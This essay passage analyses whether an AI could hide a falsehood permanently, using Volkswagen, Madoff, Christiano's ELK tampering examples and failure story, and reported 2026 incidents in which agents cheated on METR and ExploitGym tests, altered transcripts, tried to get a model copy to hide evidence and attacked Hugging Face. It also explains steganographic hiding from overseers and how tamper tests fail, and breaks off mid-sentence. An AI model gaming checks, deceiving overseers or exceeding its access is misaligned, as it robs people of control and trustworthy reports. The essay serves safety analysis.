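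American regulators measured cars' emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

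The deception lasted about seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and driving them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the tests, had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe.

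Volkswagen then faced further checks. It offered technical explanations, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested updated cars, found that they still emitted too much, and pressed for an explanation while the company's 2016 models waited for approval. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. To keep the secret permanently, it would have needed control over everyone who could test its cars on the road with a portable instrument.

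### Checks that nobody intends as checks

The road tests measured emissions, but many probes aren't aimed at the falsified fact at all. *Truth and Advantage*, an essay on AI safety, gives an example with the roles reversed, in which people try to hide from an AI that the Earth is round. While the AI knows little, they can feed it the writings of flat-earthers. As it learns more, the deception gets harder to maintain, and eventually the AI notices the shadows in Alexandria and Syene and works out the truth by trigonometry, as the Greek scholar Eratosthenes did.

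Eratosthenes needed only an angle and a distance to calculate the Earth's circumference. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun was directly over Syene, but shadows in Alexandria, to the north, showed that it was about 7.2 degrees from overhead there. That angle is one fiftieth of a circle, and he put the distance between the cities at 5,000 stadia (a Greek unit of length), so the circumference was 250,000 stadia. To hide this result, someone would have had to alter the shadows or the distance. They would then have had to alter everything else that depends on the Earth's shape, including how ships disappear over the horizon and which stars travellers see, and make all the alterations agree.

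The AI in *Truth and Advantage* uses general methods to work out what sort of world it lives in, without trying to catch anyone. According to the essay, its trainers can't stop it from using trigonometry, because doing so would ruin its capabilities.

When people are the ones being deceived, the detection hazard (the chance that they discover the falsehood in a given year if they haven't already) should tend to rise as they learn more, but it has to fall for the falsehood to stay hidden permanently. The deceiver therefore has to improve faster than they do or stop them from learning. Stopping them would be conspicuous, because people who could no longer use trigonometry would soon have trouble building things. It might be less conspicuous if an AI already built things for them and they had let the skill lapse.

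### Checks that require the real thing

Bernard Madoff's New York investment fraud survived a much wider range of checks than Volkswagen's. His clients' statements listed shares he had never bought, and his staff forged records to match. He said the fraud began in the early 1990s. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission about him from 2000 onwards. In 2006 Madoff gave the Commission's investigators the number of his account at the clearing house, where the shares should have been. He later said he had expected this to expose him within days, but the investigators never used the number to verify his trades. The fraud was undetected but still detectable, because one proper enquiry would have ended it.

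Madoff's fraud ended when clients asked for about $7 billion back in late 2008, during the financial crisis. Many of them asked because they needed the cash, not because they suspected anything. Their statements showed a total of about $65 billion, but according to the criminal complaint, Madoff told his employees that he had $200 million to $300 million left. He confessed to his sons, and the FBI arrested him on 11 December 2008.

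Madoff could print any balance he liked on a client's statement, but each withdrawal was a check he could pass only with real money. For years he passed it by paying clients out of other clients' deposits. The fund collapsed when clients holding about 11% of the total on paper all asked for their money at once. Hazards like this run of withdrawals aren't independent from year to year or from person to person, so a long calm period was little evidence that the fraud would survive a crisis.

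To pay every withdrawal its clients could make, the fund would have needed all the money shown on their statements, and then the clients would have lost nothing. Otherwise, Madoff could have kept the secret only by extending the fraud beyond the fund. If he had also controlled the banks, he could have paid his clients with false balances. He would then have had to control the shops where they tried to spend those balances, or supply the goods himself.

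A stone with the hardness, density and every other testable property of diamond is a diamond, and laboratories make such stones. If someone swaps one for the diamond an owner locked up, only its history can be false. When tiny machines fake an egg on demand, the result of every test depends on what the machines do, and they could stop or do something else at any moment. People therefore remain dependent on the deceiver, as they don't with the stone. So an undetectable fake shows a loss of control only if something has to keep producing the right results.

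### Experiments after the tampering

Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center is about an AI that can deal with every check, expected or not. He starts with a hopeful proposal. If the room looks normal but people suspect that it isn't, they could ask another AI to design an experiment that would prove their suspicion, perhaps by guiding them through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty.

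The tiny machines defeat this by faking the result, and compromised recorders or actuators defeat it too, as described earlier. Running experiments through the same sensors and actuators that the AI uses may not prevent such tampering. Anything that spoiled the experiment should then also spoil the AI's ability to act, but Christiano gives three reasons why this safeguard may fail. The AI may no longer depend on the original equipment, because it has built other tools or copies of itself. It may hide information in a harmless-looking video, so that the sensors stay useful to it but look innocent to people. Or it may accept the harm to its own abilities.

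The AI can hide a million bits in a picture of a million pixels by changing each pixel's brightness by at most one step in 256, which no viewer will notice. The owner and the AI would be looking at the same picture, but only the AI would learn anything about the room from it.

An AI that people ask to expose tampering could also propose an experiment that does its own tampering and then produces alarming readings. If it can do this in any room, whether or not anyone had already tampered with it, people learn nothing from an alarming result. Someone who thought the chance of earlier tampering was 5% before the experiment should still think so afterwards. People could insist on experiments simple enough for them to understand, but this would pit a human experimenter against a very powerful manipulator, as the Alignment Research Center post notes.

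Another idea is to count the steps an AI needs to produce alarming readings, and treat a low count as a sign of tampering. In an untampered room, the AI has to do all the tampering itself, but in a tampered room it may only need to undo some of what is already there, which should take fewer steps.

Christiano's counterexample is an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering and leaves the room in a state that takes N steps to undo. With N = 10, the AI spends 200 steps tampering, and exposing the tampering takes 10. With N = 100, it spends 1,100 steps, and exposing the tampering takes 100. Christiano says that 100 steps is more than tampering from scratch would take, so the heavily tampered room looks less suspicious than a normal one.

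His arithmetic is slightly off. Under his formula, tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps (when N = 0), and undoing the tampering at N = 100 also takes 100 steps, so undoing takes longer only from N = 101. The error is harmless because the AI can make N arbitrarily large. But the claim that the tampered room looks *less* suspicious also assumes that nobody can still tamper afresh in 100 steps. If someone can, the shortest route to alarming readings never exceeds 100 steps, however large N is.

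| State of the room | Steps spent tampering | Shortest route to alarming readings, if fresh tampering is still possible | Shortest route, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 100 | not applicable |
| N = 10 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| N = 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| N = 200 | 2,100 | 100 | 200 |

The most heavily tampered room therefore looks exactly as safe as the honest one, and looks safer only if the AI has also made fresh tampering harder. Either result defeats the test, which works only against an AI that uses fewer than 1,100 steps. In this example at least, the tampering that is hardest to expose has also done the most to remove the room from people's control. That fits step 3, although Christiano chose the formula to make a test fail, not to describe a real system.

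### Who keeps the secret

An AI that deceives its owner can also blind itself. Suppose the AI watches the vault through the same camera as the owner and connects that camera to a box that simulates the room. The AI then sees the simulated diamond too. A commenter on ELK, in an online exchange with Christiano, pointed out that the AI could no longer see real threats to its deception. An electrician might disconnect the box without the AI getting any warning, because the threats in the simulated room have nothing to do with those in the real one. The commenter concluded that the AI's predictions would on average be worse after such tampering than without it.

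Christiano broadly agreed. He thought that tampering which guarantees no signal will ever get through was rather unrealistic, and that more realistic tampering should be much easier to catch. The commenter also suggested that the AI could get round the difficulty by first building a second AI to guard the box. The chance that anybody removes the box might then be negligible.

In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the blind AI has open-loop control. It can set up defences in advance, but it can't respond to a threat it did not foresee, and each year brings some chance of one. A guard that sees the real room restores closed-loop control. The need for such a guard partly repairs the weakness in step 4 that Stuxnet exposed, which is that people can lose control of something without anyone else gaining it. That can go on for the length of an attack. But if people are free to keep trying new checks,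 a secret can hardly last unless something anticipates those checks and acts on them, and whatever does this is steering at least the part of the world from which discovery might come. The exception is a barrier so strong that it needs no guard, such as a vault at the bottom of a deep ocean, though even that works only until somebody builds a submarine that can reach it.

The guard need not prepare every answer beforehand. Nick Bostrom, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), considers how the makers of a simulated world might hide its nature from the people inside it. They could keep track of what people believe and fill in microscopic details only when somebody is about to look. If somebody noticed a flaw anyway, the makers could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation in a way that avoids the problem.

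Step 3 leaves out the possibility of editing a brain. After a check gives the true result, the deceiver could erase that result from the memory of the person who saw it. A deceiver who can't edit memories could instead discredit or silence that person, so that one person knows the truth but nobody acts on it. Step 3 should therefore include power over what people remember and pass on. This doesn't weaken the argument, since someone who can rewrite memories has more power over people than someone who can forge a gemmologist's report. It also makes the deceiver's task easier in one respect, because the secret can survive a failed fake.

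### Rival AIs as checkers

The deceiver may have to hide the truth from other AIs as well as from people, and some of those AIs may be just as capable as the deceiver. In 2021, Christiano wrote a failure story in which automated systems eventually seize the sensors that people rely on. A reader asked why no inspector AI would expose the plan to collect a large reward.

If 1,000 AIs knew of the fraud and each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be 63%, far too high for the fraud to stay hidden permanently. But a thousand copies of one model may all decide the same way, in which case the yearly chance of exposure would be closer to the 0.1% for a single AI.

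Even quite different AIs might keep quiet. Christiano expects the AIs in his story to compete constantly, mostly in ordinary ways, like the marketing systems of two burger chains, and he doesn't imagine them as one team. But he thinks many of them, despite their different values, would prefer an outcome in which people are deluded, and would therefore tend to bring it about. He has no strong view on whether they would have to coordinate explicitly.

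His main reply to the reader is that people would not understand the evidence. The plan must not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines behaving in complicated ways, or on interactions between computer systems that no person can follow and that would cost too much to test. In the story, people have watchdog AIs whose warnings lead to real changes for a time, but eventually people can't tell the true warnings from the false ones. Some auditors always report that all is well. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Their warnings carry no information because they come whether or not anything is wrong, as with the experiment that always gives alarming readings.

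A fifth way for the hazard to fall is for the deceiver to do something too complicated for people to judge. This looks like a gap in step 3, because the evidence is genuine and nobody has blocked it. But if the falsehood concerns something that people would recognise when it reached them, complexity only delays the discovery, and the deceiver still needs (c) or (d) when the consequences arrive. For example, a person who can't tell whether a factory makes weapons can usually tell when someone fires one at him. If the fact never affects anything people understand, it is doubtful that they ever based decisions on it.

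Christiano says this part of the story is more pessimistic than he expects by default. He thinks that if the evidence were comprehensible, people wouldn't need much open conflict between AIs, because they would train some systems to explain the risks to them. He also thinks it more likely that AI systems would have enough time to help people solve the underlying problem before events became incomprehensible. A rival could end the deception with even one demonstration that people could follow. A deceiver that wants to stay hidden forever therefore has to stop such rivals or win their cooperation, as well as deal with every check that people make themselves.

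## Why punishing discovered deception can favour permanent deception

Hiding a falsehood forever takes so much work that an AI able to do it could probably guard the diamond instead. It might still choose the falsehood, partly because people punish the deceptions they discover. That punishment gives an AI a reason to be honest, but also a reason to replace fakes that people would eventually expose with ones they would never discover.

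In a 2021 failure story, Christiano describes how this could happen gradually in a society that reacts sensibly to each problem it sees.

### The early frauds

At the start of the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds. People soon can't understand the designs or investment plans, so they judge the systems by results. They look at whether a company pays its shareholders, whether the balance in an account goes up, and whether their cities survive in simulated wars.

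Then some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't match any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make all seem well.

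These problems are fairly easy to fix. If the client discovers a fraud, the adviser gets a large negative reward. If someone corrects an audit, the factory's reward is based on the corrected figures, minus a penalty. The army checks on its cities by satellite as well as by radio. The systems then learn that a good figure today is only a sign of the eventual reward, which also depends on nothing looking wrong next year.

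Clients are safer as a result, because advisers stop buying into schemes that will collapse. But the systems have learned to avoid frauds that people eventually recognise, not necessarily all fraud. In his 2023 talk, Christiano describes two possible results of this kind of training. Suppose an AI ruins a server and someone gives it a low score. Training might then produce an AI that leaves servers alone, or one that makes sure nobody ever gives it a low score for damaging them. Both avoid the penalty, and he says it is unclear which one training would produce.

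### What a penalty changes

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI gets a reward of 10 for a fake and 6 for honest work, and that it loses 100 if people discover the fake. A careless fake with a 30% chance of discovery is worth 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20 on average, so honest work is much better for the AI.

The AI may be able to defend the fake, perhaps by preparing for an audit. If this lowers its payoff by 1 and cuts the chance of discovery to 1%, the fake is worth 10 − 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 8, so it is now worth more than honest work. If people responded by raising the penalty to 1,000, the same defended fake would be worth 10 − 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −1, and the AI would do better to be honest, unless it could defend a fake even more thoroughly.

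In general, a fake is worth

10 − c − pL

where c is the cost of defending it, p is the chance that people discover it, and L is the penalty. It beats honest work whenever c + pL is less than 4. Here are two better-defended fakes alongside the plans already described:

| Plan | Chance of discovery | Cost of defence | Worth with no penalty | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 100,000 |
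|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | none | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Careless fake | 30% | 0 | 10 | −20 | −290 | −29,990 |
| Defended fake | 1% | 1 | 9 | 8 | −1 | −991 |
| Very well defended fake | 0.01% | 2 | 8 | 7.99 | 7.9 | −2 |
| Undetectable fake | 0% | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An AI that can produce only the careless fake and the defended fake becomes honest when the penalty reaches 1,000. If it can produce every fake in the table, it never becomes honest, because as the penalty rises it switches to fakes that people are less likely to discover. The penalty doesn't deter the undetectable fake, since nobody ever discovers it. Only the cost of defence can make that fake less attractive. If that cost were 5 instead of 3, honest work would beat the undetectable fake at any penalty.

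Penalties for discovered deception remove careless fakes, leaving either honest work or very well defended fakes, depending on which the AI can achieve. A penalty that keeps a weak AI honest may lead a stronger one to make its deception permanent.

Here, p is the chance of discovery at any time while people can still punish the AI. If a fake has a 1% chance of being detected each year and auditors look back only one year, p is 1%. If they can look back fifty years, p rises to about 40% and the defended fake is worth about −30. A longer period deters more frauds, but any fraud still worth committing has to stay hidden for longer.

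An AI can also make pL small by reducing L. If people lose the power to punish it, discovery no longer harms the AI, so it has no need to hide anything.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, whether or not the AI calculated anything, so this problem can arise even though real AIs aren't given a table like this. If nobody notices a fake during training, it counts as a success, and training makes such fakes more likely.

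### How the story ends

In Christiano's story, people keep adding checks. They audit the auditors and put cameras in the auditors' offices, so that nobody can threaten an auditor unseen. If somebody tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred other cameras will show it. Each new layer makes existing frauds riskier, and an AI can benefit only from a fraud that gets past every layer.

Meanwhile the world becomes harder to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives sound informed only because AI assistants supply their talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant.

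When drones begin to steal and kidnap, regulators add more cameras and complicated bookkeeping so that somebody always pays for the harm a drone does. People don't understand the system, but they can see that it keeps them safe, and by every measure they have, they are healthier and happier than before.

By this stage humans have no good way to improve their sensors. They can use existing sensors to train an AI to build better ones, but the AI will be optimising something they can already measure. Christiano thinks real improvements come from people recognising a new idea or anticipating a problem, which by then is hopelessly slow.

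The systems prevent any disaster that would show up on camera, because they can forecast it and they lose reward if it happens. The disaster that finally comes leaves people dead or powerless, but it doesn't appear in the reports. Machines insert weaknesses into some sensors and physically destroy others. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

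This ending only partly fits the argument. The machines falsify the record forever, and they take control of the real world to do it, much as steps 3 and 4 require. But they have also reduced L to zero, so they don't need to fool people, as in the last case in Christiano's talk.

A reader asked Christiano what would happen to the people. He thought the machines would most likely either kill them incidentally while taking the sensors, since that would probably be the easiest way to deal with them, or spend a negligible share of their resources keeping them alive and happy, but without power. The second outcome could be quiet disempowerment if the people never noticed, but Christiano doesn't say that they wouldn't. Giving every person a convincing false world might well take an AI more resources than locking them out of the data centre, so an AI strong enough to make its tampering undetectable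 may not bother to do so.

### AIs that want something else

In the story, every system is still trying to make things look good to people, or to some improved version of human judgment. When another reader objected that such an AI would have to be too stupid to tell a measurement from the thing it measures, Christiano replied that the systems understand the difference clearly. The drones in the war game know that the city has fallen, but training has made them care about the report.

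He also describes AIs with other aims, including one that cares only about its own reward data, meaning the numbers used to train a model it identifies with. This AI would only have to take over the machines it physically runs on, so sensors elsewhere, such as cameras, could stay accurate. People would probably notice the seizure, so the AI would have to defend those machines against them, but once it could do that, it wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

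The other kind of AI has some unrelated goal and behaves well in training because it wants power later. It can do the honest work, collect the 6, and wait, so it doesn't need to fake anything. When it acts, it only has to stop people from taking back whatever it controls. Penalties teach an AI like this to be patient. It wants to make its power permanent, and any deception about its goals is temporary.

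Christiano expects both kinds of AI to cause trouble somewhat earlier than the systems in his story. He thinks more technical solutions are available for them, but that adding or strengthening sensors would help much less. Punishing discovered deception favours permanent deception mainly in AIs that care what the records will show.

### How likely the story is

Christiano doesn't offer the story as his main prediction. He says that in the story, making AI systems try to do what people want is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also assumes that systems keep pursuing what their training rewarded, which he later called one of the least realistic parts.

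The percentiles mean that Christiano expects between one in ten and one in five futures to be at least that extreme on any one count, not that the whole story is that likely. If the three counts were independent, between one in 1,000 and one in 125 futures would be that extreme on all three. But they clearly aren't independent, and a less extreme future could still end the same way, so we can infer little from the percentiles about how likely the story is. In the talk, which also covers takeover by power-seeking AIs, Christiano calls his conclusions fairly plausible and puts their probability at "tens of percent".

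Readers had several doubts about the ending besides the missing whistleblower. One thought other failures would come first. For example, AI-written propaganda might drive people collectively insane, or researchers using AI to improve their safety methods might lock in a subtler mistake. Christiano answered that the AI systems in the story can still protect people from propaganda, and that researchers do use AI to help them, though this may not change the basic dynamic.

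Another reader doubted that society would be so competent, and Christiano shares the doubt. He sketches a version in which AIs commit fraud and steal everywhere, people shout at each other, and the ways of correcting these problems break down much earlier. People also lose control in that version, but nothing is hidden from them.

Someone else asked why people couldn't use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while humans still understood enough to stop. Christiano agreed that they could, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

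In the talk, Christiano explains why all the systems would turn at once by comparing it to a revolt or a coup. As long as most AIs behave, they will stop any AI that tries to seize its sensors. But if an AI expects the others to join in, seizing its sensors becomes a reasonable strategy. Defending the undetectable fake in the table might reduce its value by 50 when the other AIs resist and by only 3 when they take part, which would make it worth −40 or 7. A war or a few visible successes could lead the AIs to expect others to join in. Until then they would all do honest work, and their good record would be weak evidence of what they would do afterwards.

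### Agents that cheated on their tests

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer) repeatedly tried to get good scores by faking or bypassing the work. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating by the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was trying to measure how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for the model to complete it half the time. It got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400,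 when it left out the attempts with cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The model also tried to conceal some of its misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which it had attempted to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such things, since OpenAI would then probably catch worse behaviour too. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post. METR says the review concerned confidential details and that it changed no conclusions because of it.)

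The following month, agents at OpenAI went much further. They were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have no solution. Honest work on an impossible task earns no reward, so in the arithmetic above, a fake would be worthwhile whenever c + pL is less than 10, instead of less than 4.

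OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the automated scorer would also check the transcript of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

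So the agents tried to make the cheating look legitimate. Some worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, and others on altering transcripts or interfering with the scoring. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag.

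When the agents believed that the check was stricter, they looked for a better-defended fake instead of giving up, as the arithmetic would suggest for agents with no honest way to earn the reward. But the arithmetic doesn't explain everything they did. Agents that had already seen their flag assumed that the scorer would disqualify them, and others pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments, arguing that they had no score left to lose. That argument is partly right, because a penalty that an agent already expects can't deter it from anything more. But the volunteers were helping other agents to score, and the arithmetic assumes that each AI looks after its own reward. A few agents decided that the attack was unethical and refused to take part.

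At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, and all the alterations METR noticed were small tests. None of the agents seems to have found a way to erase earlier evidence during the period METR examined. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries METR found in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI was referring to different attempts or different logs. METR warns that it might have missed subtler changes, partly because it relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

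Both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, with little sign that they were trying to fool people. The agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning.

OpenAI's technical report traces some of this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a good reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, but it had not noticed this one, so the agent's chance of being caught was zero and the size of the penalty made no difference.

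People noticed signs of trouble several times before they understood it. A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents, but they decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff shut the service down and resumed testing on 7 July with tighter restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after another alarm the day before. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

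The p in the arithmetic is therefore the chance that somebody sees something odd, understands what they have seen, and acts on it while they still can.

People discovered all these cases within months, so none of them can show that an AI can keep a falsehood hidden permanently. They are better evidence about incentives, because the agents expected a check and responded by trying to fake the evidence it would rely on.

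OpenAI now says it is expanding the use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. In the arithmetic, this raises the reward for honesty on impossible tasks above zero, which reduces the advantage of faking without giving the agent a further reason to hide it. The graders must distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, or an agent could earn the reward by giving up.

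If the next models cheat less often in tests, that won't necessarily be good news. METR said in June that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be honest, a careless cheat or a careful cheat. An honest model always passes a set of tests, a careless cheat passes 10% of the time, and a careful cheat passes 99% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is honest rises from 33% to 48%, but the chance that it is a careful cheat rises almost as much, to 47%, because the tests mainly rule out careless cheats.

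Christiano similarly warned in his talk that if people train away every failure they can correct, the systems may learn that bad behaviour has to be on a larger scale to succeed. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". According to METR, ordinary testing before release can't establish whether a model has become more honest or only better at evading its monitors, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

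## How much of the world the loss of control covers

According to step 4, whoever has power over people's checks decides what happens in the affected part of the world. When an AI has that power, the size of that part depends on which fact the AI is hiding. The agents that cheated on ExploitGym were trying to fool one automated scorer. An AI would have to fool jewellers and insurers to hide a missing diamond, and nearly everybody to hide what the world's factories are making.

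### The reach of a fact

The reach of a falsified fact is the set of human actions whose observable results depend on that fact, so it includes every action that could reveal the falsehood.

The reach of the missing diamond is the set of actions whose results depend on whether the diamond is there. It includes opening the vault but not boiling an egg at home. To hide the theft forever, the AI has to respond to or block every action within the reach, but it can ignore all others. Permanent hiding therefore requires power over only the actions within the reach, and it implies loss of control over the world only if the reach includes most of what people do.

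| False claim | Actions the AI must answer or block | What people can still steer |
|---|---|---|
| A guard stayed awake one night long ago, and all traces of that night are gone | None | Everything they could steer before |
| The diamond is in the vault | Opening the vault; selling, insuring, lending or showing the stone; borrowing money against it; coming across the real stone elsewhere | Everything that doesn't depend on the stone |
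| The world's factories make only what their records show | Buying, using, weighing or dismantling goods; visiting plants; checking deliveries of materials and electricity; ordering a factory to change or stop | Matters that need no particular goods, such as whom to befriend, and these only while food and medicine keep arriving |

### A detail of the past

The lie about the guard needs no defence because the traces have faded. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) describe this fading using mutual information, which here is the number of bits the present carries about the past. They consider a system that moves between a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. If it can get from any state to any other, doesn't run in a strict cycle, and has no memory beyond its present state, the information about its past shrinks towards zero exponentially fast.

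Suppose the guard was equally likely to have slept or stayed awake one night, and left his chair by the window if he slept and by the door if he didn't. Every year there is a 10% chance that a cleaner moves the chair to the other place. After one year, the chair's position carries 0.53 bits of information about whether he slept. After five years it carries 0.08 bits, and after twenty about 0.0001. Someone guessing from the chair after twenty years would be right 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

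Some traces last much longer. Sober and Steel point out that a system that settles permanently into one of several states can carry information about its past forever. Branching in evolution can also offset the loss of information, because an ancient ancestor may have many living descendants that each preserve a little evidence about it. Many faint traces can likewise add up to better evidence about the guard. After ten years, a guess based on one chair is right only 55% of the time, but the majority of a hundred independent, equally faint traces would be right about 86% of the time.

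A trace can also survive for a long time before anyone knows how to read it. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) revisits his failed prediction that scientists would probably never know what colour dinosaurs were. People had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but researchers didn't show until 2008 that they can preserve melanosomes, pigment-bearing structures whose shape is related to colour. Two years later, a team inferred reddish-brown stripes on the tail of the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx*. According to The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, colleagues at first dismissed the idea of looking for melanosomes in fossil feathers as a whim, and researchers still argue about the colours.

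Turner warns that one success doesn't show that scientists can recover most lost facts. But a deceiver can't always tell whether a trace is gone or just hasn't been studied yet. To be certain of never being caught, an AI that lied about the colour of dinosaurs would have to destroy the feathers, including those still in the ground, or control the laboratories that study them. Palaeontologists would lose control of some of their work, but almost everyone else would go on as before.

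### The diamond

The owner of the diamond could take it to any of thousands of gemmologists, and the loss of control covers every one of these possible visits. The AI doesn't need power over all the gemmologists, because every visit starts at the vault door, and the AI can block any visit if it controls the door.

Blocking visits becomes suspicious if it happens too often. Suppose a door that nobody has tampered with jams on one visit in a hundred. Three jams in a row would happen by chance only once in a million. The AI would need a variety of ordinary-looking excuses, or a fake good enough that it could let some visits go ahead. Even if the AI controlled the door, the owner could still see the real stone at an auction.

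Real substitutions tend to be discovered the first time someone uses the object normally. Westminster Extra's *Jail for woman who switched jewellery stones* describes a customer at the jeweller Boodles who swapped a locked bag of seven diamonds for a similar bag of pebbles. A search of her handbag didn't reveal the switch, but the shop found the pebbles the next day when it checked the bag she had left.

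Tampering with a stored valuable can be revealed by checks that have nothing to do with its owner. *JPMorgan’s mystery ‘nickel’ rocks*, a news report, describes bags of supposed nickel that left a Rotterdam warehouse and were found to have the wrong weight because they contained stones. A search of the warehouse then found stones in the bags behind nine contracts belonging to JPMorgan. In *Invalidation of nine nickel warrants and Asian hours nickel trading postponement* (2023), the London Metal Exchange cancelled the nine warrants (documents of ownership for stored metal) and delayed the restart of nickel trading in Asian hours by a week. Six days later, in *Completion of nickel warrant checks and confirmation of Asian hours nickel trading* (2023), it reported that an inspection of all bagged nickel under warrant in its licensed warehouses had found nothing else wrong. Anyone hiding stones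 in another of those warehouses would have faced that inspection because of the discovery in Rotterdam.

Even so, losing control of the diamond affects only a small part of what the owner can do. He can't sell it or give it to his daughter, but he can still change jobs, move house and vote. He loses more if he is counting on the diamond for his old age, because more of his plans then depend on it.

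An AI that could deceive every gemmologist on Earth would be very powerful. But if it used that power only to hide this one theft, other owners would still get true reports and could act on them. Their control would be insecure, but they wouldn't yet have lost it.

### What the world's factories are making

Christiano and colleagues mention a factory in Tanzania that AIs built and people don't understand. It might secretly be making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. If it also makes the goods people expect, relatively few people would have a chance to notice the drones. The AIs must deal with visitors, inspectors, and anyone who wonders why the factory uses so much electricity. This takes more work than guarding a vault, but people have so far lost control of only one factory.

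They could still lose everything else to the drones. Reach measures how much the AI must control to keep the secret, not how much harm could result from it. Once the drones leave the building, their effects are everywhere, and the AI must either hide those effects too or give up secrecy.

Hiding what all the world's factories are making would be much harder. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) puts the world total at more than 300 million firms, with about 13 billion supply links between them. That averages about 43 suppliers and 43 customers per firm. If no two firms shared a trading partner, five links would be enough to reach more firms than exist. Real firms share many partners, and most links would carry no sign of what a distant factory was hiding, so this only roughly indicates how connected the economy is.

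If the factories stopped making food and medicine, people would notice the shortage, so the AI would have to keep supplying these goods. It would also have to account for any materials and energy that went into anything else. Besides inspecting factories, people order them to close, ban chemicals, and switch production to vaccines in an epidemic. If a closure would expose the secret, the AI has to prevent it or fake it, so the AI decides whether the factory really closes. When hiding a fact requires control over this much, it is fair to say that people have lost control of most of the material world.

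### Why one lie calls for others

The AI may have to control more than what the original fact affects, because covering it up creates new facts to hide. If the AI forges an insurance inspector's report, it must also guard against somebody asking the inspector what he saw. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of someone who falsely claims to have been on a business trip and, when asked about it, adds that it involved secret negotiations with a major client. The listener is pleased and wants to ring the boss to thank him, so the liar has to say that the boss is out of the office.

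Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, explains this by saying that facts leave marks on one another. If you show a geologist a pebble and say it came from a particular beach, she may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock. A liar who knows no geology can't predict which details will expose the lie.

How far the lying spreads depends on how many further lies each lie needs. If the average is m, one lie needs m more, those need m² more, and so on. The expected total is

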